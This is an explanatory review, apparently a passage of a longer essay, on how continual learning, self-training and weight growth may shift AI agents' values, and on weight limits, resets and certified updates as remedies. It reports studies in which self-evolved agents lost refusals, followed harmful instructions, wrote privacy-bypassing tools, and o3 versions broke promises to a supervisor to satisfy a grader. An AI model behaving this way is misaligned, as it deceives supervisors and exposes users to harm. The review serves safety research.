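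The model's internal signals also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, so reasoning seems to have kept the change out of its answers. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text hid roughly half as much of the drift as real reasoning did, though Kaplan is less sure of this estimate. The developer of the daily assistant could test it with reasoning on and miss the drift until they turned reasoning off to save money.

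### Which kinds of training change values?

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training then teaches it to favour answers that people or other models rated higher. Bhatia and colleagues put Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages.

Supervised fine-tuning set most of the models' values early. When the smallest Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When it was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, its neutral answers rose by only 0.01 and its supportive ones by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions, but the models copied the stances in the data. About 72% of the relevant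 WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

Standard preference training changed these values much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They think the effect is usually small because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets differ more in style than in values. To test this, they made a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, training with direct preference optimization (DPO) raised support for immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) had no effect, probably because it penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour.

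These experiments show how a base model first acquires values. A continual learner already has some, so *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a better comparison. The researchers took four finished assistants from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on mathematics or programming. They then measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and power-seeking.

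| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Results that shifted by a clear margin | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Results equivalent to the original model's | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

The reinforcement learning here rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. The result is encouraging for the daily assistant, which also learns from rewards. But the assistant's rewards come from programmers' reactions, which are easier to exploit than such checks.

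After supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 results improved and 30 deteriorated. Weight growth might produce this mixed pattern if it disturbed values regardless of what a model was learning, but learning to imitate mathematical solutions might also produce it.

Measurements of the models' internal signals are weak evidence against simple growth as the cause. Elcock and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average internal signals for contrasting examples, such as requests it should refuse and requests it should accept. Supervised fine-tuning shortened several of these distances, and the changes in distance tracked the changes in behaviour. If fine-tuning had just enlarged every signal, the distances would have grown.

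They also tried adding a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities. On two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.68 points to 2.29. It pulled the models back towards their earlier behaviour whether the change had been good or bad, so it also undid some improvements.

### Agents that train themselves

An agent may lose some of its safety training without seeing any harmful examples. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after self-training, in which a model learns from tasks that it or another part of the system generates. They call such unintended, harmful changes "misevolution".

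One of the methods Shao and colleagues tested, Absolute-Zero, has a model invent coding problems, solve them, and learn from whether its solutions work when run. After this training, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 became less safe. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 also became less safe after learning from generated planning tasks. When the researchers repeated the Absolute-Zero training on two of the smaller Qwen models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

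An agent that had taught itself to use a computer changed in a more obvious way. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the Absolute-Zero models with a short round of safety training. Its rate of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still lower than before self-training. A longer round might have worked better. The result could reflect the rigidity described earlier, where a network responds less to each correction as its weights grow, but Shao and colleagues did not test how easily the model would have learned from the same safety training before self-training.

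The weight growth hypothesis predicts gradual decline without harmful data, but so does the hypothesis that learning to solve tasks overwrites some of the model's safety training. Shao and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which safety training is shallow and easily eroded. Measuring weight norms alongside the safety tests would have been a useful first check, although weight norms and safety scores could have changed together for unrelated reasons.

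Agents can change in similar ways while their weights stay frozen. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model kept notes on strategies that had worked. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it had any notes and 54.4% afterwards. Telling it to treat the notes as references and make its own decisions raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

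Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of change more systematically in *SEABENCH*. They gave personal assistants built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna a series of ordinary tasks and let them revise their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. One assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked to, which it could then reuse where those details should have stayed private.

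In the final tests, 43.9% of the evolved assistants' answers were unsafe, compared with none from assistants that had not revised anything. But Das and colleagues had searched for cases like these. Across every task they tried during the search, the evolved assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). This smaller difference better indicates how much self-revision matters, though these tasks were not a random sample either.

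If the daily assistant also keeps notes, its developer should delete them from a copy before blaming its weights for a change in behaviour.

### When a smaller update does more harm

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area makes it misbehave much more broadly. Experiments on why this happens have examined weight size more directly than any study above.

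Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine. To confine the bad advice to medicine, they had to penalize the model for changing its answers in other areas. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

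The researchers then compared a narrow solution with a broad one, each learned entirely in an adapter, a small set of added weights like those that LoRA trains. They multiplied each adapter's weights by a range of factors and measured how well the model predicted the bad medical advice. The broad adapter reached a lower loss than the narrow one, with a smaller norm.

The broad solution was also more stable. The narrow solution deteriorated faster when the researchers mixed random noise into the adapters, and it turned into the broad one when they removed the penalty and continued training.

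A possible reason is that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and behave differently on them. When it fails to recognise one, it gives a low probability to the bad advice it is supposed to predict, which results in a high loss. The loss is 4.6 when the model gives the answer a probability of 1%, compared with 0.7 at 50%. A model that always gives bad advice never makes this mistake. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis and had not yet tested it.

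Limiting weight growth might therefore make values worse in some cases. A penalty on the adapter's norm pushes training towards the solution that fits the data with the smallest weights, which here was the broadly misaligned one.

However, when the researchers scaled up the weights of some adapters trained with a weaker penalty on changes outside medicine, the model became broadly misaligned. Before scaling, it had given no misaligned answers to the general questions and seemed to have learned only the narrow task. Adapters trained with a stronger penalty stayed harmless outside medicine when scaled up.

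These results can both hold because they compare different things. The smaller solution was worse in the first, which compares updates that point in different directions, while the larger one was worse in the second, which lengthens a single update without changing its direction. Suppose an update has two parts, one that produces bad advice only on medical questions and one that produces misbehaviour everywhere. Suppose also that misbehaviour on general questions appears only when the part that acts everywhere is larger than 1.

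| Update | Narrow part | Broad part | Norm | Misbehaves on general questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad solution | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Strong penalty | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Strong penalty, doubled | 6 | 0 | 6 | No |
| Weak penalty | 3 | 0.6 | 3.06 | No |
| Weak penalty, doubled | 6 | 1.2 | 6.12 | Yes |

If all three solutions taught the model to give bad medical advice, a penalty on the norm would favour the broad one, because its norm is lower (2 versus 3). Yet doubling the weak-penalty update pushes its broad part over the threshold, so the size of an update does matter, but the effect of size depends on the update's direction.

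The scaled-up adapters are the best evidence so far for the evaluation link in language models. Researchers changed only the size of an adapter's weights, and the model's answers to general questions went from acceptable to misaligned. This growth was uneven because the original weights stayed the same. Scaling had this effect only because the adapter had already learned something harmful from its training data.

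Continued training could lengthen an update in much the same way. If programmers' reactions to the daily assistant contained the same slight flaw every night, 100 small updates in one direction could add up to a large one, and a tendency too weak to notice in January could be obvious by April. But the assistant would be learning the same lesson more thoroughly, and the developer could prevent this by correcting the reward.

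According to Kaplan, Galichin and colleagues found in 2026 that fine-tuning works by strengthening or weakening a model's existing internal features, not by adding new ones. If so, a model's values could change when a few existing features gain influence relative to the rest, and uneven weight growth would also cause that shift in influence.

How the learning rate varies during training seems to matter less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to teach a model the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour. None of the 29 learning rate schedules they tried produced a better aligned model that fitted the training data equally well, though they tried them on only one model and one subject. They could also partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the harmful fine-tuning from its internal signals beforehand.

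### Other explanations for changed values

**Training data.** Kaplan's experiment varied the advice in the training data but kept the number of examples, the questions and the learning rate the same for every version of a model. If the training algorithm took steps of roughly constant length, as Adam does, the weights should have grown by similar amounts in each version. Yet the models trained only on correct advice differed little from the originals on self-interest and oversight. Qwen, with reasoning off, lost 43 points on self-interest after training only on harmful advice.

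Growth alone can't explain that difference. It might still matter over a longer period, because two passes through 6,000 examples is very little training compared with a year of nightly updates.

Changes caused by data should also be reversible with different data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the same models when the answers were of similar length. Before they matched the lengths, a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from the answers' lengths. If weights mostly grow during training, growth alone would not explain why the good behaviour kept coming back.

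A model might also learn **reward-seeking**, which means aiming for whatever is rewarded by its grader, the person or system that scores its answers during training. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for it by changing what models believed about the grader.

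Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on artificial documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the opposite. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

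| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version favored the grader far more strongly. Its weights had probably grown too, but if growth had just sharpened its preferences, its other preferences should have strengthened as well. Højmark and colleagues checked this on 14 coding tests by setting other pairs of authorities against each other, such as users and developers. The models' preferences between these barely strengthened during training, while their preference for the grader grew much stronger. The change was therefore specific to the grader, which points to what the training rewarded as the cause.

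Reward-seeking could easily look like value drift. If the daily assistant had become a reward-seeker, its behaviour might change overnight when the developer adjusted the reward, even though its underlying preference for a high score had stayed the same.

**Selection.** Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more common, along with any traits those answers happen to share. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution:

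Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, z̄ is the average of z, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. The first term is selection, which depends on whether answers with the trait tend to earn more reward. The second covers changes in the trait itself as training alters the model.

Suppose the daily assistant asks before editing in half of its answers. If training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, it will ask in 55% of answers after one update. Asking becomes more common even if the reward was for something else, as long as the two usually occur together.

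The researchers tested the equation on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. They measured traits as patterns of activity in the model's twelfth layer and trained only the layers after it, which made the second term zero. Over 20 updates, a pattern's initial association with correct answers helped predict whether it became more or less common.

Selection can also favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied. Roughly, this is because a trick that works on one kind of task doesn't work on the others, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. The daily assistant does varied work for many programmers, so it might face this pressure for as long as it keeps learning.

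Weight growth does not appear in the Price equation, but it could affect how fast selection works. Growth could lower the effective learning rate, which would bring w closer to 1 for every answer. It could also sharpen the model's output distribution, which would leave less variety to select from. For example, the update that took the assistant from asking in 50% of its answers to 55% would take it from 1% to only about 1.2%. Either effect would slow a change in values that something else had caused.

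### The rescaling test

A developer could test whether weight growth has changed an agent's values by shrinking a copy's weights to their earlier size and checking whether its old preferences return, but it is difficult to choose what to shrink.

In the earlier example, the assistant weighs speed and caution to choose between a quick patch and a thorough fix. Suppose that over a year its weight on speed has grown from 1 to 3 and its weight on caution from 1 to 2, so that it now prefers the quick patch.

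| Version | Weights (speed, caution) | Weight norm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | (1, 1) | 1.41 | Thorough fix |
| After a year | (3, 2) | 3.61 | Quick patch |
| All weights shrunk equally | (1.18, 0.78) | 1.41 | Quick patch |
| Three quarters of the update removed | (1.5, 1.25) | 1.95 | Thorough fix |

Shrinking all the weights equally restores the original norm but doesn't change the assistant's preference in a design this simple, so the test would miss uneven growth.

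Shrinking the update (the difference between the new weights and the old ones) restores the preference. But it also removes three quarters of what the assistant learned, so it would restore the preference whatever had caused the change. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this problem is serious in practice. It found that one main direction of change accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning, and that the weights moved along it at a steady rate. Halving such an update may therefore be much like going back to the middle of training.

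A better test would be to shrink each layer's weights to the norm they had at release, without changing their direction. This would undo uneven growth between layers while keeping the pattern each layer had learned. If the assistant went back to preferring the thorough fix and could still use the libraries it had learned about during the year, growth would be the likely cause. If it kept its new preference, the cause would more likely be what it had learned, or growth within a layer.

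The result could still mislead. Where activation normalization fully cancels the size of a layer's weights, shrinking them won't change the assistant's behavior until it starts learning again. In other layers, shrinking the weights may damage the assistant, because the layers learned to work together at their new sizes, and this damage might happen to bring back the old preference. As a control, the developer could shrink the same layers by the same set of factors but assign the factors to layers at random. If the old preference came back just as often, its return would be little evidence that growth had caused the change.

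The developer could also run the test in reverse by taking the release version and scaling up the weights in each layer to the size they reached a year later. This copy would have the growth without the learning. If it also chose the quick patch, growth alone could explain the change. The developer should question each copy more than once, with reasoning on and off, because a single set of answers could differ by several points by chance.

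## Can weight limits and periodic resets keep values in place?

Weight limits can stop an agent's weights from growing, but the proportions between weights can still change, and these determine how the agent ranks its options. Resetting an agent to an earlier version can restore its old values along with its old knowledge, but this only helps if that version had the right values. Researchers developed most of these methods to keep networks able to learn, so their experiments mostly measured accuracy or reward, not the agents' preferences.

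### Three ways to limit weights

Weight clipping caps each weight separately. Elsayed and colleagues start each layer's weights at random values between −s and s, where s might be 1/√n for a layer with n inputs. After every update, they reset any weight outside the range from −κs to κs to the nearest limit. With 100 inputs and κ = 2, the upper limit is 0.2, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.15 stays the same.

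Regularization toward initial weights pulls each weight back toward its initial value. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an extra loss term for the distance between the current and initial weights. If the term uses the squared distance, it pulls every weight a fixed fraction of the way back at each update.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, shrink a whole layer at once. After each update, they multiply the layer's weights W by

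c = (λ‖W₀‖ + (1 − λ)‖W‖)/‖W‖,

where W₀ is the layer's initial weights and λ sets the strength of the correction. If a layer started with a norm of 5 and has grown to (6, 8), which has a norm of 10, then λ = 0.1 gives c = 0.95. The weights shrink to (5.7, 7.6), with a norm of 9.5.

Biases need a different factor. Oh and colleagues multiply each layer's bias by the product of the factors for that layer and all the layers before it. They prove that, at least in plain feed-forward networks with activation functions like the ReLU, this shrinks every output by the same proportion, so the correction itself cannot reorder the outputs. They also prove that a layer's norm cannot grow past ‖W₀‖ + √B/λ, as long as no single update changes the squared norm by more than B. With ‖W₀‖ = 1, B = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, that limit is 2.

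In the earlier rescaling example, the daily assistant's weights on speed and caution grew from (1, 1) to (3, 2), which made it prefer the quick patch. The table shows each correction applied once, at an exaggerated strength.

| Correction | Weights (speed, caution) | Weight norm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 3.61 | Quick patch |
| Clipping at 2 | (2, 2) | 2.83 | Thorough fix |
| Moving 60% of the way back to (1, 1) | (1.8, 1.4) | 2.28 | Thorough fix |
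| Soft Weight Rescaling with λ = 0.6 | (1.91, 1.27) | 2.29 | Quick patch |

The last two corrections produce almost the same norm but opposite choices. Soft Weight Rescaling weakens the preference, which undoes sharpening, but keeps the existing ranking. The other two restore the old ranking here, and they would do so even if programmers had come to want quick patches. Clipping would also leave weights of (1.5, 1) unchanged, because they are within the limit, although they already favour the quick patch.

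Soft Weight Rescaling might still prevent some drift if a developer used it from the start. Oh and colleagues prove that it brings the ratio between two layers' norms closer to its initial value, so it counters uneven growth between layers. They leave its use in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to future work. Because transformers have residual connections, rescaling a layer can change the ranking of outputs.

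The experiments don't show one method to be best. When Elsayed and colleagues trained networks on streams of images and reshuffled the labels every 2,500 images, both clipping and the pull toward initial weights maintained performance, but performance kept improving only with clipping. They think this is because a pull toward a fixed point also erases useful weights. In tests by Oh and colleagues, a large image network reached 43.5% accuracy with Soft Weight Rescaling, 38.7% with a pull toward initial weights and 39.1% with neither. On smaller networks, Soft Weight Rescaling, the pull toward initial weights and ordinary weight decay scored within two percentage points of each other.

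Only one of these experiments looked at behaviour as well as performance. Elsayed and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO for so long that their performance began to fall, and weight clipping prevented the decline. Without it, successive rounds of updates changed the robots' policies by growing amounts. Clipping kept these changes small, but small changes can add up, so this doesn't show that the robots' preferences stayed in place.

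*RL Forgets!* (2026) reports that a related penalty on weight changes reduced forgetting by 13.7% during continual reinforcement learning of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images. Penalizing the size of an update may be riskier for values than for skills, since the broadly misaligned adapters described earlier had smaller norms than the narrow ones.

### A fixed norm does not fix the ranking

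Suppose the assistant's developer holds the norm of its two weights at exactly 1.41, much as Normalize-and-Project does for whole layers. Training can still turn the weights from (1, 1) to (1.15, 0.82), where the quick patch scores higher, 1.31 to 1.28. Turning the weights just over 8 degrees is enough to reverse the preference.

An update of length 0.01 turns the weights by about 0.4 degrees. Twenty such updates in the same direction would reverse the preference, and a random walk would typically take about 400. If the norm had grown to 14.1, reversing the preference would take about 200 updates in the same direction. Weight growth therefore slows this kind of drift, and limiting the norm removes that protection.

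Norm-Anchor Scaling also leaves direction free, so it cannot fix the ranking either.

### Resetting to random values

Periodic resets in deep reinforcement learning largely go back to Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested whether an agent could recover from learning too much from its earliest experience. They let a SAC agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 observations, updated it 100,000 times on those observations, then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million more observations.

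In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per observation performed poorly. The researchers gave its recorded experience to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly. The data had been good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from them.

To remedy this, they reset some of the agent's layers to random weights at regular intervals but kept the replay buffer, its store of past experience. They reset only the last of five layers in an agent that played Atari games, every 20,000 steps. Its average score over the middle half of runs rose from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is human performance. They reset SAC's networks completely every 200,000 steps, and its average on simulated control tasks rose from 501 to 656 out of 1,000.

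Resets also corrected critics whose value estimates had diverged. On one task, hundreds of thousands of ordinary updates had not brought the estimates back to normal, but an agent with resets learned a near-perfect policy. In this case a reset repaired an agent's evaluations, although Nikishin and colleagues measured only value estimates and returns.

Resetting a whole network to random weights erases the agent's values along with its skills, and the agent then relearns both from the replay buffer. The new network would start without any preference change that weight growth had caused. A change caused by flawed rewards could return, because the same rewards would still be in the buffer.

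A full reset could work for a small critic or reward model, which a developer can retrain from stored data. It is impractical for a whole language model because the developer would have to repeat its pretraining. Partial resets erase less of what the agent learned, but they still erase some. One such method, Shrink and Perturb, multiplies the current weights by a fraction and adds a share of newly drawn initial values.

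### Avoiding the drop after a reset

An agent with random weights performs badly until it relearns its task. Nikishin and colleagues' agents often recovered within a few thousand steps, but a real robot could do a lot of damage in that time.

One solution is to keep several networks (an ensemble) and reset them in turn. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) tested this in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent must earn reward while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behaviour, such as the number of collisions, low. Ordinary resets made this measure very high during training, and the ensemble avoided that. Unlike most reset experiments, this one measured something developers care about besides reward.

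*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) explains why an ensemble can still lose performance after a reset. Each network proposes an action, and the critic of the network that has gone longest without a reset scores the proposals to set each one's probability of being chosen. A network that has just been reset can therefore still control the agent. In the paper's tests with one update per observation, the ensemble's performance fell sharply after resets.

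AltNet prevents this by alternating between two networks. The active network controls the agent, while the passive one learns from the active one's experience and the shared replay buffer. At fixed intervals, AltNet swaps their roles and resets the previously active network to random weights. Each network trains for a full interval before it acts.

Maheshwari and colleagues tested AltNet on four simulated control tasks, with one or four updates per observation. AltNet had the highest average return in seven of the eight combinations, and on average did about 38% better than SAC without resets and 12% better than SAC with ordinary resets. Two networks with half as many weights each did about as well, so the benefit of the second network wasn't simply added capacity. AltNet also worked with PPO, which has no replay buffer. On a long task with a simulated ant, its return was nearly twice that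 of ordinary PPO.

These experiments measured only returns. The passive network learns from the same rewards as the active one, so it would probably pick up the same bad lessons. AltNet also needs a large replay buffer, and its performance fell noticeably when the researchers cut the buffer from a million observations to 400,000. The developer of a coding assistant might not be allowed to keep users' sessions long enough to fill a buffer that large.

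### Resetting to a moving average

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, tried to keep more of what a network had learned. Their method trains a fast network, the hare, and keeps a slow-moving average of its weights, the tortoise. After each update, the tortoise's weights become

θ_tortoise ← μθ_tortoise + (1 − μ)θ_hare,

where μ is just below 1. At regular intervals, the hare's weights return to the tortoise's.

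This method avoided sudden drops in performance and usually helped. In one Atari agent that already used other resets, the average score over the middle half of runs rose from 0.83 to 0.89. In a simpler agent, it rose from 0.24 to 0.29, but resetting the last layers to random values every 20,000 steps raised it to 0.33. Harder resets also worked better on one difficult image task. Lee and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the size of a network's weights and its accuracy on new images, so smaller weights may not explain the benefit.

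The average is too recent to protect values for long. The Atari agents used a μ of 0.995 and reset the hare every 4,000 updates. At that μ, the tortoise lags behind the hare by about 200 updates, so if the hare's weights drifted at a steady speed, each reset would undo only about 5% of the drift since the last one. The daily assistant makes 1,000 updates a night, so a reset would return it to a version from earlier the same night. An average that lagged by a month would need a μ of about 0.99997.

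Elastic Reset, which Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed for language models in 2023, periodically resets the model to a moving average of its weights, then resets the average itself to the original model. With μ = 0.999 and a reset every 1,000 updates, the original weights still make up 37% of the average when the model is reset to it. A steady drift would therefore level off, leaving the model about 1,000 updates' worth of drift from the original just after each reset, however long training continued.

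Noukhovitch and colleagues reported higher rewards with less drift in tests that included a question-answering chatbot. They used "drift" mainly to mean the loss of a model's original language abilities as it learned to earn more reward. A method that keeps a model near its original weights might also preserve its values, but their tests did not establish that.

Resetting a *reference model* helps a model keep learning, but it also makes value drift easier. During reinforcement learning, many developers penalize a language model for departing from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference. This penalty can hold the model back as it improves, so ProRL, a training method that Nvidia researchers published in 2025, periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the model. The replacement doesn't change the model's own weights, but the penalty is then measured from the new reference.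 If each reference allows a small departure from the last, the total departure has no limit.

### Resetting to an audited checkpoint

The most natural reset target for values is a saved version that developers have tested thoroughly. Safety training now usually comes near the end, so little later training can undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that continual learning would remove this last-mover advantage. Resetting to the tested version would restore it until the next update.

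No experiment described here has tested whether this keeps an agent's values in place over many cycles. Restoring the old weights is bound to restore the old preferences, but it has three drawbacks.

The most obvious drawback of a reset is lost learning. If the developer of the daily assistant restores January's version in April, the assistant loses what it learned about new programming libraries in those three months. Retraining it on the stored sessions would restore that knowledge, along with any bad habits the sessions taught.

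Resets also bring back old errors. Suppose January's version asked permission before every trivial change, and programmers spent February correcting this. Resetting to that version in April would undo their work. A developer would have to keep a list of corrections and apply them again after each reset.

The saved version may also have drifted already. Suppose the developer audits the assistant each month by comparing it with the last approved version, and saves it as the new reset target if it passes. Kaplan's most sensitive test could reliably detect a drift of about 3 percentage points. If the assistant drifted by 2 points a month, it could pass every audit and still be 24 points away from the release version after a year. Comparing each month's version with the release version would probably reveal the drift by the second or third month. But if the release version had a hidden flaw, every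 reset would preserve it.

### How often to reset

The interval depends on how fast the weights grow. If the norm rises tenfold every 10,000 updates, as it might under exponential growth, it is 10^(n/10,000) times its original size after n updates. Keeping it within 10% of that size requires a reset after

n = 10,000 × log₁₀(1.1) ≈ 410 updates.

The daily assistant would need more than two resets a night, so it could never keep a full night's learning. Rescaling its weights every 410 updates would control the norm just as well and preserve much more of what it had learned.

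Slower growth leaves more time. In the earlier example of 100 normalized weights, with a starting norm of 1 and steps of length 0.01, the norm takes 2,100 updates, or about two nights, to grow by 10%.

A 10% limit is arbitrary, though. For values, the relevant threshold is the growth needed to change a ranking. Suppose only the assistant's speed weight grows, at the exponential rate above. Starting from (1, 1), it must grow by a third before the assistant prefers the quick patch, which takes about 1,250 updates. If two other options were so close that 1% growth would reverse their ranking, the reversal would take only 43 updates. No single reset interval can protect every preference, and the closest choices change first.

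Researchers have instead chosen intervals that improve performance. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the best interval depends on how quickly an agent recovers and how badly its early training has affected it, and sometimes a single reset was enough to help. Maheshwari and colleagues reset their agents every

200,000/(updates per observation × number of networks)

observations. With two networks and four updates per observation, this means every 25,000 observations. When they stopped the resets partway through training, performance declined, even though the agent had seemed to finish learning.

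### Updates that provably keep earlier behaviour

A different approach limits updates according to their effect on behaviour. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, 2026) introduced one such method, CertAlign. It confines later training to a region of weights in which every policy provably keeps the behaviour learned on an earlier task.

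The same researchers set out a closely related method in detail. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, begin with an agent that already behaves safely and proceed in three steps:

1. List every situation in which some action is unsafe, and mark the safe actions.
2. Find a large box around the current weights, with a lower and upper limit for each weight, in which the agent's top choice is always safe. To check a box, calculate bounds on the network's outputs that hold for all the weights inside it.
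3. Train on the new task as usual, but clip each weight back into the box after every update.

The check in the second step uses an argument about probabilities. Suppose two of three actions are safe. If the network gives them a combined probability of more than two thirds, at least one must have more than a third. The unsafe action has less than a third, so it cannot be the top choice.

For the assistant with weights of (1, 1), the largest certified box with equal sides lets each weight move by just under one seventh, or about 14%. At the worst corner, (1.14, 0.86), the assistant still narrowly prefers the thorough fix. Ordinary clipping also confines weights to a box, but that box is centred on zero and its size isn't based on the agent's choices. However, the certified box excludes some harmless changes, such as growth to (10, 10).

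The researchers tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. They trained agents on one map with 16 squares, then on another with the holes in different places, and checked whether the agents were still safe on the first. They compared SafeAdapt with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which pulls weights back towards their earlier values, with a stronger pull on weights that mattered for the earlier task.

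| Training on the second map | Dangerous squares on the first map where the agent still chose safely | Safe attempts at the first map | Success on the second map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This experiment measured whether agents kept making a particular kind of choice, which is closer to a test of values than measuring accuracy or reward. It also shows that a strong enough reward for something else can outweigh a pull toward earlier weights.

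The test environments were tiny. SafeAdapt's other game had a 5 × 5 grid. The largest map had 64 squares, and performance on the new task fell slightly there. Anisimov and colleagues tested CertAlign on Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, a simple landing simulation in which the agent normally receives eight numbers describing its situation and chooses from four actions.

SafeAdapt's guarantee requires a complete list of dangerous situations and an agent that always takes its top choice. Nobody could list every conversation and codebase that a coding assistant might encounter, and language models usually pick their words with some randomness. The researchers also expect the certified region to become too restrictive for larger networks. Even if the method scaled, the developer would have to calculate a new region whenever programmers wanted to change a protected preference.

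## Can offline consolidation keep values in place?

Offline consolidation can probably preserve an agent's values if the material it covers includes examples of them, but it can also preserve values that have already drifted. During consolidation, the agent takes on no new outside tasks while it replays or reorganises what it has learned. Unlike a reset, which deletes recent learning, consolidation is meant to fit that learning in alongside older learning.

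Machine learning researchers often call this "sleep", but they use the word for three different things:

- **Shrinking weights** that learning has enlarged.
- **Replaying old experience**, so that new learning doesn't overwrite it.
- **Moving recent context into weights**, so that a model can still use text it no longer has in front of it.

Of the three methods, only shrinking the weights corresponds to synaptic downscaling. The other two are meant to prevent forgetting and can leave a network's weights larger than before.

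### Noise that shrinks weights

The closest artificial counterpart to synaptic downscaling comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Watkins, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Using Sinusoidally-Modulated Noise as a Surrogate for Slow-Wave Sleep*, simulated a spiking network, in which neurons communicate by brief pulses as real ones do. Each neuron learned a feature, or small visual pattern, and the network tried to rebuild natural images by adding a few features together. For a single neuron, the learning rule is

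ΔΦ ∝ a(I − Φa),

where Φ is the feature, a is the neuron's activity and I is the image. The part in brackets is the error, meaning whatever the rebuilt image still lacks.

The conventional version of this network also keeps every feature at a fixed length, which requires a calculation across all the weights at once. The researchers left this step out because they wanted the network to use only information available at each synapse. The features looked reasonable early in training, but they kept growing until their neurons fired continuously, and the features ended up meaningless.

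Using the same learning rule, the researchers then alternated the images with periods of random noise whose strength rose and fell in a slow wave. The features of neurons that fired during the noise shrank until those neurons rarely responded to it, and the rebuilt images kept improving.

The learning rule suggests why this works. If a neuron's feature has grown to 2 and the neuron fires with an activity of 1, an image containing 2.5 of that pattern leaves an error of 0.5, so the feature grows. With the same feature and activity, noise containing only 0.1 of the pattern leaves an error of −1.9, so the feature shrinks.

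The evidence is limited because Watkins and colleagues show the activity of only a few representative neurons and didn't have enough computing power to train the network until its features settled. But they used the same starting weights and learning rates with and without noise, so the noise probably caused the difference.

In Scientific American's *Lack of Sleep Could Be a Problem for AIs*, team member Garrett Kenyon compared the unstable network's behaviour to hallucination. He also wrote that most AI researchers never encounter this instability, because they can use mathematical operations that have no equivalent in living neurons. Rescaling every feature to a fixed length is presumably one such operation. So the experiment supports the link between weight growth and instability for Hebbian networks without weight control, but it doesn't show that a language model needs sleep.

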